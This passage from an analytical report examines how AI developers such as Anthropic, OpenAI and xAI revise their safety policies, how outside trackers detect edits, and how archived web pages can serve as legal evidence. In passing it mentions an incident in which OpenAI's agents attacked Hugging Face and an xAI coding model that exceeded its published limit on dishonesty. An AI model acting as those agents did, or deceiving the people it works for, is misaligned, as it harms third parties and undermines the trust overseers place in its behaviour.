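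The policy now includes an example. Suppose that in a normal year, more computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

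In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed but AI tools bring it back to that speed, the tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them. Under version 3.4, this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that the threshold has been hard to define.

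That is a plausible reason, but a small change to the definition can determine whether outsiders see the full Risk Report, because Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses this threshold and the company redacts important parts of the public version. Anthropic's two logs also describe the April edit a little differently. On the web page, Anthropic wrote that neither of the two main changes significantly altered the policy's substance. In the policy's own changelog, it took the same general view but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

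### Goals that Anthropic expects to change

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has put many of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. These plans are public goals that the company says are "not hard commitments". It can revise them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it couldn't meet it. It promises to keep past roadmaps online, and it must discuss any changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports.

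The archive matters because a company can replace a goal after either meeting it or failing to meet it. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, saying it had launched them. Readers need the old roadmap to check whether the projects Anthropic launched match the ones it had planned.

### Dropping the pause commitment

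Anthropic made the most important change to its policy publicly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This commitment applied whether or not competitors did the same. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

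Anthropic's explanation is still in the introduction to version 3.4. The company argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

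The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic still commits to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

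Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance, and withdrawing it beforehand is more honest. But the old commitment was most valuable in a close race with less careful rivals, which is the situation where Anthropic now declines to be bound. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and how safe its competitors are. An outsider could easily identify a broken promise to pause, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had misjudged a rival's unreleased model.

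Anthropic published the new text, the old text and a post explaining its thinking, so the change wasn't hidden, but it was still a major weakening of what the company had promised. OpenAI, by contrast, didn't list the edit that made its cyber threshold stricter, though few safety advocates would oppose that edit. Critics confuse disclosure with substance when they treat every unlisted edit as a betrayal, and companies do the same when they answer criticism of an edit by pointing out that they published it.

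Anthropic could still have disclosed the change better. In the policy's changelog, it describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to its post for a summary, but the changelog itself doesn't record that the commitment was removed. If the link stopped working, the entry for the policy's largest change would be less informative than any other.

A company can also relax its safeguards without editing its policy. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Comparing versions of the framework wouldn't show that OpenAI had used this exception, because the text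 would stay the same. A developer should therefore log each use of an exception alongside its policy edits.

### Separate compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their best-known safety policies separate from the documents they wrote to comply with the law. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says that it addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI states that it maintains its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, for SB 53.

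This affects which edits a developer has to justify under SB 53. If OpenAI weakened a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it didn't have to explain the change publicly. A critic could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, and that the compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases. The statute doesn't clearly settle the point.

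OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. It says it uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires, and a company might promise less if every voluntary promise became enforceable. But readers now have to follow both documents to see how OpenAI handles a risk. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, while the compliance document includes a related category, "harmful manipulation", and calls OpenAI's approach to it exploratory.

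OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update to the compliance document. Its legal department oversees the process. OpenAI makes no such promise about smaller edits, although the EU's code requires a changelog for every update to the framework that a company gives to the AI Office.

### Promises on ordinary web pages

Some safety promises are on web pages that have no version number. In early March 2025, Anthropic removed material from its website about the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration in 2023, and did not announce the removal. After outsiders noticed, the company said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

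If so, the removal changed no policy, and the problem was that Anthropic didn't explain it. A reader who finds a promise missing can't tell whether the company has abandoned it, moved it or just redesigned its site. Anthropic could have prevented this confusion by leaving a short notice at the old address with the date, a link to the earlier text and a statement that the commitments still applied. Any developer that removes a safety promise from a page should leave a similar notice saying whether the promise still applies.

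### Which edits are material

SB 53 doesn't define "material", so companies need a working test. One test is to apply the new text to past decisions and treat the edit as material, however short it is, if any of them would have changed. The edit from version 2.1 to version 2.2 is material by this test because Aldmoor 4, which scored 54%, needed extra safeguards under version 2.1 and wouldn't have needed them under version 2.2.

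Testing a new policy against past decisions won't show every effect of the change. Anthropic says that the situation its dropped commitment addressed hasn't yet arisen, so the new wording might not have changed any earlier release. The company should therefore also test the new text on cases it can foresee, such as having a dangerous model while competing closely with other developers.

Some edits change who can check the company's decisions without changing the decisions themselves. In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. No safeguard changed, but fewer people may now be able to object if the public version leaves out something important. Similarly, OpenAI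 removed its promise to send documents to its board without being asked. An edit should count as material if it could change what the company does about a model or what anyone else can find out.

Companies and their critics will still disagree about whether some edits are material. The best protection is to publish every edit and label the ones the company considers material. Readers can then compare each label with the text, as they could when Anthropic called its footnote on insiders minor. If a company publishes only the edits it considers material, outsiders can't check how it chose them.

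### Whether advance notice would help

A developer could publish a draft of a policy change some weeks before it takes effect. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests this would catch mistakes, since readers found the ambiguity in its research threshold only after version 3.0 was in force. Adler objected to OpenAI's rewrite within a day of its publication. If the new framework had still been a draft, OpenAI could have restored the fine-tuning tests, or explained why it was dropping them, before the old rule lapsed.

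Advance notice of a policy change has to include the proposed text. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it would publish a revised framework later that year, with "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". The new version came nearly ten weeks later, but that description did not mention fine-tuning, so nobody could have used it to object to the change on fine-tuning.

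A waiting period would be harmful if it delayed urgent protection. OpenAI was right not to consult the public for a month before it extended monitoring to Astra in August 2026. Stricter rules should take effect at once, and looser ones after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. If an edit tightens some rules and loosens others, the company can split it in two. A looser rule should also not apply to a model that staff have already begun testing. Otherwise, a company could see a bad score, announce a higher threshold and wait for it to take effect.

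The main drawback of advance notice is that companies might write vaguer policies to avoid amending them. A rule that requires "appropriate safeguards" never needs an amendment. Advance notice also doesn't let outsiders stop a change, so its effect depends on whether employees, customers or officials care enough to object. But 30 days is a short delay for a rule meant to last a year, and a company that can't wait that long to loosen a safeguard is probably doing it for a particular release.

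## Tracking policy changes from outside the company

Companies don't announce every change to their safety policies, and their lists of changes can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in April 2025. Several outside groups therefore run trackers that keep dated copies of policy pages or lists of versions and report what has changed.

### How a tracker works

To track Aldmoor's safety framework, somebody first has to choose a web page and tell the software which part of it contains the policy. In Open Terms Archive, a free system for tracking the terms of online services, a volunteer does this by writing a short file with the page's address and the section to read, as its *Main concepts* explains. The choice of page matters because Aldmoor gives each version of its framework a permanent address. A tracker that watched only the address of version 2.1 would never notice version 2.2, so it should also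 watch the page that lists the versions.

The software then fetches the page on a schedule and saves what the company's server sent, which Open Terms Archive calls a snapshot. It extracts the policy text and leaves out menus, advertisements and cookie notices. If volunteers later find that the software has been extracting the wrong section, they can extract the text again from the old snapshots.

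Next, the software compares the new text with the previous version. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether anything changed, and comparing sentences shows what changed. Many differences have nothing to do with policy, such as a date that reads "three days ago" or a tracking code inside a link, so the software needs filters to discard them. A filter that is too broad will also discard real edits. For example, a filter that ignored changes to numbers would miss that Aldmoor raised its threshold from 50% to 60%.

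Finally, a person or an AI model judges how important the edit is, and the tracker publishes it. Judging importance is the hardest step to automate, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Aldmoor's edit, for example, changed only one digit, but it means a model that scores 55% no longer needs added safeguards.

### The existing trackers

The Midas Project's Watchtower deals most directly with AI safety policies. According to Gallagher, writing in the group's own publication, it tracks changes to the major companies' policies and violations of them. Its entries contain arguments as well as records, so readers can check a quotation against the company's document but have to decide for themselves whether the company broke its rule.

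The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker covers the sixteen companies that promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. On February 19, 2025, nine days after the deadline, the group reported that most of them had not fully kept the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). The tracker rates each company's progress but doesn't record later edits to the policies.

METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, with a link to each. The index doesn't evaluate them, and METR states that listing a document is not an endorsement. The first eight match the number on Anthropic's own page, so an outsider can check the list easily. But the index dates versions only by month and places both 3.1 and 3.2 in April 2026, so someone judging a release from the middle of that month would need the exact dates.

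AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, is probably no longer maintained. His forum profile lists the site under "Previously" and researching donation opportunities as his current work. When he was still updating the scores, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Readers can still use it as a source on past practices, but a missing entry for 2026 doesn't mean nothing happened.

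Open Terms Archive mainly covers the terms that users agree to, such as privacy policies. A 2024 preview of its website listed 28 documents from 12 generative AI services (Open Terms Archive gives the jurisdictions as the European Union and China). But anyone can run its software, so a volunteer could use it to track the safety frameworks of all 12 companies that have published one.

ConductAtlas is a commercial service that tracks about 800 documents from more than 340 platforms, including several of OpenAI's safety pages. According to its *How the archive is captured and verified*, Anthropic's Claude models help rate the severity of each provision, so one AI developer's model helps assess a competitor's policies. A bigger problem is that the severity scale measures the effect on users, such as the rights they lose or the money they could owe. Aldmoor's higher threshold takes no rights away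 from its customers, so it might get a low rating even though it removes a safeguard.

| Tracker | How often does it check? | What does it keep? | Who pays? | Who judges? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Gallagher gives no schedule | Written analyses of changes and violations | Donors; many participants are volunteers | The Midas Project | Yes for quotations, less so for interpretations |
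| Seoul Tracker | Assessed companies after the February 2025 deadline | Ratings on five parts of the promise | Same | The Midas Project | Partly, by reading the policies |
| METR's index | No stated schedule | Version numbers, months and links | Foundations and other donors | Nobody | Yes, against the companies' own lists |
| AI Lab Watch | Probably no longer updated | Scores and the information behind them | Unfunded at its launch | Stein-Perlman | Partly, where the evidence is public |
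| Open Terms Archive | Several times a day | Snapshots and extracted text | Public grants and donors | Analysts and volunteers | Yes, with free software and downloadable histories |
| ConductAtlas | Daily, where it can reach the page | Original files, hashes, times and addresses | Subscribers | Claude models, with human oversight | Partly, by comparing the texts it displays |

A tracker's funding affects its independence and how long it is likely to last. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to models. The French ambassador for digital affairs sponsored Open Terms Archive until January 2026, and the project is looking for new funding. Its donation page lists an estimated annual budget of €4,463, excluding grants. ConductAtlas' archive is free to read, and its *Pricing* page lists subscriptions with alerts at $4.99 and $19.99 a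 month. Customers who pay for alerts may prefer too many to too few, which gives the company little reason to filter strictly.

### A false alarm about OpenAI's system cards

On September 5, 2026, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) described an edit to OpenAI's safety page as the "removal of several linked system cards and technical reports" and the addition of a "Load more" button. Someone who read only the first half of this description could think OpenAI was withdrawing its safety documents, less than two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

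The two versions of the text, which ConductAtlas (2026) displays side by side, suggest that OpenAI merely shortened the list and put the rest behind a button. On August 19 the page listed 14 documents. On September 5 it listed the first ten in the same order, followed by the words "Load more". The four missing documents were the last on the old list: the system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, two addenda to it, and an addendum about image generation. The only document labelled a technical report was among the ten still showing, so the summary was also wrong about technical reports.

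Lower down in the same record, ConductAtlas explains that readers can still reach everything through the button, and rates the change as low severity. Anyone who read the whole record would probably understand what had happened. But the captured text doesn't prove that the four documents were still available, because it contains only what the page showed before anyone clicked. A checker would have had to press the button and open each document to confirm that.

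Any tracker that compares text can make this mistake, because a paragraph that moves behind a button disappears from the capture just as a deleted one does. The count of edits doesn't show how much changed either, because ConductAtlas's software treated the whole list as a single sentence. It recorded "1 sentence modified", and would have recorded the same if OpenAI had deleted 13 of the 14 documents. The record also gives September 5 as the effective date, but that is the date ConductAtlas detected the change.

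Most of the changes that ConductAtlas has recorded on the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework concern the page's presentation. ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) lists 22 changes between July 4 and September 30. It rates 15 of them low, and all 15 affect things like the page's title, a loading indicator or links to other articles. It finds no material change in two and gives no rating or description for the other five. In early September, it twice reported that OpenAI had removed a reference to an article about the Hugging Face incident. The reference was one of the page's changing links to recent articles, so its removal doesn't suggest that OpenAI was trying to hide the incident.

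The same history lists the document as eight sentences long, which is far too short for the framework itself. ConductAtlas is apparently tracking the page that introduces the framework, so it could miss a change to any of the rules. A reader who saw repeated entries of "no substantive change" might conclude that the framework had stayed the same, when the tracker may never have captured it. Before relying on a tracker, a checker should open one of its captures and check that it contains the policy text.

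### What the published hashes prove

ConductAtlas publishes a SHA-256 hash for each version it captures and calls these hashes a "tamper-evident record". But it holds both the captures and the hashes, so it could replace both without a new visitor noticing. It also calls its archive "append-only", but a visitor can't confirm this from the website alone.

The hashes become useful once someone outside ConductAtlas has a copy of them. Anyone who saved the August hash (e3ad32c8...) at the time could later check whether a file from the archive was the one ConductAtlas originally captured. ConductAtlas could extend this protection to its whole archive by anchoring a list of its hashes with an outside party every day.

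ConductAtlas also refers readers to copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, where they exist. Those copies are better evidence because a different organisation holds them. A checker should compare the text rather than the hashes, because a website can send slightly different code on each visit even when the policy has not changed.

Even an anchored hash would show only what ConductAtlas had stored, not whether OpenAI had published it. No evidence suggests that ConductAtlas has altered a capture, but a company could raise the possibility in a dispute. One person runs the service, and ConductAtlas' *Terms of Service* (2026) warns customers not to use it as the sole basis for legal decisions. However, a note on ConductAtlas' change records calls them suitable for legal filings.

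Open Terms Archive is easier to verify because it lets people download whole histories, as its *tosdr declarations* shows for one collection. If the people running that collection rewrote an old version, anyone who had already downloaded the history would have a conflicting copy. An outsider can also run the same software on the same page to check whether it extracts the same text.

### The chance of missing a short-lived edit

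A tracker that fetches a page once a day will catch any edit that stays up for at least 24 hours, as long as the fetch works. It can easily miss a shorter one. If an edit is live for six hours and could begin at any time of day, the chance that the daily fetch falls within those hours is 6/24, or 25%. For fetches at regular intervals:

- Chance of catching an edit = hours the edit is live ÷ hours between fetches, up to a maximum of 100%

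A weekly fetch would catch the six-hour edit less than 4% of the time, and a fetch every six hours would always catch it. If two trackers each fetch the page once a day at unrelated times, the chance that at least one catches the edit is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, compared with 25% for one tracker. If they coordinate to fetch 12 hours apart, the chance rises to 50%.

These figures assume that edits are equally likely at any hour, but staff usually change web pages during the working day. ConductAtlas made both captures of OpenAI's safety page a few minutes after midnight UTC, just after 5 p.m. in San Francisco. If it fetches the page at that time every day, it will miss any mistake that OpenAI posts at 9 a.m. and corrects by 3 p.m.

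A company that knew a tracker's schedule could also time its edits to avoid detection. Suppose the tracker fetches a page at 6 a.m. every day. The company could post a new text at 7 a.m. and restore the old one at 5 a.m. the next day, and the tracker would miss an edit that had been live for 22 hours. If the tracker fetched the page at a random time each day instead, it would miss the edit only if the first day's fetch came before 7 a.m. and the second day's came after 5 a.m. The chance of that is 7/24 × 19/24, or 23%, so the tracker would catch the edit 77% of the time.

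Few companies are likely to go to this trouble over a safety policy, since readers would miss such a brief edit too. A company is more likely to publish a new policy too early and withdraw it within hours. A capture from those hours would show what the company was planning while there was still time to object.

### Changes that trackers cannot detect

Trackers can only copy what a company publishes. No outside tracker would have detected R. Osei's correction to Aldmoor's test score, because the score was in an internal database. Trackers would also miss changes to approvals, objections and the redacted parts of a safety framework.

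A company can also change what it does without changing its written policies, and outsiders can sometimes detect this by testing its models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by OpenAI's models on more than 400 social issues. A shift in refusals can reveal a change in moderation that the company never announced. Similar tests might show that a model had started answering dangerous questions about viruses, but they couldn't show that staff had stopped running a safety test before each release.

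A simpler problem is that trackers can miss a new version published at a different web address. xAI published the December 2025 version of its framework as a PDF on one of its servers and the June 2026 version on another, under a different file name. A tracker monitoring the first address could keep reporting no change, because xAI left the old file unchanged. Trackers can reduce this risk by also monitoring the pages that link to a policy and regularly searching for new copies.

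OpenAI's safety page has a similar limitation. In September 2026, the newest system card it listed was the GPT-5.3-Codex card from February. OpenAI lists newer cards, including those for its GPT-6 models, on a separate site called *Deployment safety*. Someone who followed only the safety page would have received an alert about four old documents and no alerts about the newer cards.

### What trackers have led to

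Trackers have been most successful at getting companies to explain themselves. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In February 2026, the Midas Project's questions about Deep Think led Google to disclose that it had run additional safety evaluations.

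Journalists also rely on trackers to find stories. The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its May 10, 2025, deadline for a final safety framework, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported it four days later. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes TechCrunch's coverage. xAI published the framework on August 20, more than three months late. The publicity may have helped, but xAI had already promised to publish one. When the framework's limit on dishonesty became an issue a week later, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* used AI Lab Watch's work. Outside AI safety, journalists used Open Terms Archive's data in 2021 after the email provider ProtonMail cooperated with law enforcement, according to the archive's *Impact on personal data protection*.

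The most serious accusation so far is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune revised Nolan's article about the dispute the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to say that the company disputed the claim. Readers who saw only the original headline might have thought that a violation had been established.

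Much of this evidence comes from the trackers themselves or from journalists who used their work, and it can't show what the companies would have done otherwise. No company in these cases restored a safety rule it had weakened. Publicity seems to be enough to get a company to release a statement or an overdue document, but probably not to make it reverse a commercially important decision.

Tracking can also bring a small organisation into conflict with a very large one. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation, and that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, responded with his own account. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Several trackers depend on one person or a few volunteers, so a legal dispute or a new job could end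 a tracker. Its records are more likely to survive if other people have already downloaded them.

### Do trackers reward companies that publish little?

A tracker can catch a company breaking a promise only if the company made one. Critics could show that xAI had exceeded its limit on dishonesty because xAI had published a numerical limit. If it had promised only to "monitor honesty carefully", outsiders could not have shown that it broke the promise. Critics can also compare the nine versions of Anthropic's policy in METR's index, but a company with no policy has none to weaken. If journalists and the public mainly notice broken promises, companies have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

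Trackers can reduce this problem by reporting what companies haven't published. An older copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. Scorecards can also reward openness. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade partly because of its relatively strong transparency.

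Press coverage can undo some of that credit. Axios ran its article about the same index under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The article reports that Anthropic ranked first, but with a grade of only C+.

SB 53 requires California's largest developers to publish a framework, so they can no longer avoid the problem by publishing nothing, but they can still write a vague one. Johnston, quoted by Nolan, complained that the law sets a very low floor because companies can choose and revise their own plans, as long as they follow them and don't lie about them. Stelling and colleagues found that many published commitments are already too vague to check, so a tracker that gave credit for every promise would reward wording that nobody could test.

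A better approach is to give credit only for promises specific enough for an outsider to check, and to report separately whether the company kept them. xAI would then get credit for publishing its limit on dishonesty and a mark against it for releasing a model that exceeded the limit. A company that had promised only to take honesty seriously would get no credit.

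## Preserving a web page so that it can serve as evidence

If a company disputes a tracker's record of its old safety policy, someone will have to show who copied the wording and how. Copies in web archives are usually the most convincing, because the archive has no stake in the dispute. The largest web archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. It holds more than 1 trillion captures, according to LIMSWiki's *Internet Archive*.

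### How the Wayback Machine makes and replays a capture

The Wayback Machine collects most pages with a crawler, a program that downloads a page and follows its links to more pages. Anyone can also request a capture through the Save Page Now feature. The crawler saves the web server's response in a WARC file, the standard format for archived web material. The file includes the response headers, which give technical details such as the date and the type of file.

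A web page is usually made up of several files. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which a typical page needed 76 separate requests for text, images, scripts and style sheets. A crawler may fetch these files hours or days apart, and may never fetch some.

When someone opens a capture, the Wayback Machine reassembles the page by rewriting its links so that the browser requests each file from the archive instead of the original site. If the archive has no copy of a file from the right moment, it supplies the copy closest in time, however large the gap. The single date shown at the top is the date of the main file.

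Suppose Aldmoor's policy page loads its table of thresholds from a separate file. The archive captures the page on June 10 but doesn't capture the table until July 2. Anyone who opens the June 10 capture will see a threshold of 60%, although Aldmoor didn't publish that number until June 16.

*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) describes a mismatch in an archived weather forecast from December 9, 2004. The rebuilt page showed rain and cloud icons beside a clear-weather satellite image that the archive had captured nine months later. Of the 128 other files the page used, 34 were missing from the archive. The rest were captured between 1.8 months before the main file and 8.1 years after it.

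A file captured later than the page it belongs to isn't always the wrong version. Suppose the archive captured a page on March 1 and its logo on June 1. If the site's server reported in June that the logo had last changed in January, the same logo was already there on March 1. If the server reported a change in April, the archived logo is newer than the archived page.

The same three researchers applied this kind of test more widely in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015). At most 38.7% of the rebuilt pages they examined were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Many of these faults, such as a missing advertisement, would not matter to someone checking a safety policy, because they don't change the policy's wording.

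Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that people can have confidence in the date displayed on an archived page, but that parts of the page may come from other dates. Since 2017, readers have been able to check this through a link labelled "About this capture", which lists how much earlier or later the archive captured each image, script, style sheet and frame, according to Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Playback… now with Timestamps!* (2017). If a policy is also available as a PDF, a checker should use the PDF, because it normally holds all its text in one file.

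### Altering how an archived page appears

Mismatches can also be deliberate. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could exploit three weaknesses to change what people saw in the Wayback Machine without breaking into it.

- Some scripts assemble a web address only when they run, so the archive can't rewrite the address in advance. The browser then fetches the file from today's web, and whoever now owns that address controls what arrives.
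- On the live web, browsers stop an advertisement in a frame from altering the page around it, because the two come from different sites. In the archive, both come from the same site, so this protection disappears. The attacker has to plant the code before the capture.
- If a file is missing from the archive, the owner of its address can publish a new file there and have Save Page Now capture it. The archive then supplies it as the closest match.

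To demonstrate the first weakness, the researchers found a 2011 capture of the Reuters home page that still requested a file from an address nobody owned any more. They bought the address, replaced a news story with text and a picture of their own, and switched the attack off once they knew it worked.

Lerner (2017), in *Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web*, reports at least one vulnerable capture for 73% of 2,692 sites that had been among the 500 most popular in some year, and for 80% of 7,000 sites from a broader sample. The researchers also tested 840 archived pages that courts, lawyers and federal agencies had cited in 991 legal documents. Fifty-seven were vulnerable, and an attacker could have controlled the whole page in 37 of those.

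These figures count opportunities for attack, but Lerner knew of no actual attacks. In most cases, only the owner of one address could have carried one out. None of the vulnerable legal captures depended on an address that was for sale.

Before the researchers published, the Internet Archive blocked the attack on the Reuters page by adding headers that stop browsers from loading files from outside the archive. It also introduced the list of capture dates, partly to expose files that someone had added later.

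The first repair was incomplete. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) used their own websites to test eight archives and found that in seven, including the Wayback Machine, a site's owner could change a capture's appearance after the archive had made it. In the Wayback Machine, their script opened one of the archive's own pages that lacked the protective headers, such as an error page, and used it to bring in new text.

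A site's owner can also deceive an archive during the capture. The Wayback Machine's crawlers all came from a single network registered to the Internet Archive, so a website could easily recognise them and send them a different page from the one its readers saw.

An AI company owns the website where it publishes its safety policies, and it might want to change the record. If it planted a script in a page, the script would remain in the captured file, where an expert could find it. Sending the crawler a different page from the one visitors see would leave no such trace, so a second copy captured with an ordinary browser is valuable.

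David Rosenthal, a digital preservation specialist, concluded in *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) that legal evidence should rest on the source file the archive collected, not a picture of the rebuilt page. In the Wayback Machine, adding "id_" after the date in a capture's address normally brings up that file without the archive's changes.

A checker should hash the source file as well as the rebuilt page, because a change in the rebuilt page's hash is very weak evidence of tampering. Aturban and colleagues opened each of 16,627 captures from 17 archives 39 times over 442 days, and hashed the whole rebuilt page each time. More than 88% of the captures produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time. The causes included the archives' own banners, scripts that ran differently on each visit, and newly added files that the archives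 now used as the closest match for part of the page.

### What US courts ask for

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, anyone who offers a web page as evidence has to authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the page is what they claim it is. Joseph (2015) divides this into three questions: what was on the website, whether the exhibit accurately reflects it, and whether the site's owner was responsible for it. If the judge finds enough evidence on these points, the jury still decides whether the page is genuine.

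Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017) treat government websites as self-authenticating, meaning that they need no outside evidence of authenticity. An AI developer's policy page doesn't qualify on that basis.

In *US v Gasperini* (2018), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that a trial judge had been entitled to admit screenshots of Wayback captures as evidence. Fabio Gasperini had appealed against his conviction for computer intrusion, partly because the jury had been shown the screenshots. The Internet Archive's office manager had testified about how it captures pages, and had compared the screenshots with the archive's own records.

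Bringing a witness to court is expensive, but since December 2017 a written certificate has often been enough instead. Two rules allow this, and someone who saves a safety policy may need both.

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates. A qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. This suits a capture in the Wayback Machine.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. This suits a copy of the policy that someone downloaded and kept.

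The other side must receive notice before the trial and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Under Rule 902(14), matching hashes show only that the exhibit is the same as the file on the computer of the person who saved the page. That person still has to explain where the file came from.

The Internet Archive provides a standard affidavit for court cases, which confirms that a printout matches the archive's records. It doesn't confirm that the company wrote the text, or that every part of the page dates from the same day. In July 2013 the archive charged $250 per request, plus $20 for each page or $30 for a downloadable file such as a PDF, so an affidavit covering five PDF versions of a policy would have cost $400.

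Some litigants have tried to avoid the affidavit by asking for judicial notice, in which a court accepts a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Wayback captures qualify.

In *Valve Corporation v. Ironburg Inventions Ltd* (2021), a patent dispute over video-game controllers, the Federal Circuit held that the contents of Wayback Machine pages were suitable for judicial notice because nobody could reasonably question the archive's accuracy. IP Intelligence Report's *Federal Circuit Takes Judicial Notice of Wayback Machine Evidence of Prior Art* (2021) predicted that trial courts would follow.

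Five months later the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in a dispute over an online auction. The buyer, Davie Shoring, relied on website terms that limited what it owed to 20% of its bid. The trial court took judicial notice of the terms in a Wayback capture and awarded the seller only $35,500, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion. The appeals court reversed, holding that a private internet archive falls short of the standard for judicial notice, as Justia's *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Inc* (2022) summarises. It also rejected a separate printout of the terms because Davie Shoring hadn't properly authenticated it.

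The Fifth Circuit reasoned that captures are not "self-evidently reliable" and that somebody with personal knowledge has to vouch for them, according to National Law Journal's *5th Circuit Raises Bar for Website Snapshots* (2022). Davie Shoring had submitted no such evidence, though the court did not find that the capture was wrong. The Fifth Circuit's position is the more sensible one given the research on mismatched and altered captures, and an affidavit costs little compared with a lawsuit.

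Besides requiring authentication, courts restrict hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. This should rarely keep out a safety policy in a case against the company that published it, because federal Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when its opponent uses them. State courts have their own rules, and California's Attorney General would probably bring a case under SB 53 in a state court, which would apply the California Evidence Code.

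### Qualified timestamps in the European Union

Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures and related services, courts must presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the stamped data hasn't changed since. A timestamp is qualified if it meets the regulation's technical requirements and comes from a provider that a national authority has approved. All member states must recognise qualified timestamps.

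An opponent can still dispute the date on a qualified timestamp, but has the burden of disproving it. Courts can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but they don't have to presume that it is right.

The presumption covers the file but not its origin, so even a fake Aldmoor policy could carry a qualified timestamp. The timestamp is useful when other evidence, such as an independent archive's capture, shows that the text came from Aldmoor's website.

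### Choosing where to save the page

Perma.cc, run by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, captures a page when a user requests it. Users get ten free captures and then pay. Archive.today also captures pages on request, but it removes scripts and keeps only a static version. In Kirchner and colleagues' tests, Archive.today was the only archive whose captures a site's owner could not change later.

The identity of Archive.today's operator is unknown, so a court would have trouble finding anyone to sign a certificate. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to stop linking to the site, citing evidence that the operator had altered captured pages.

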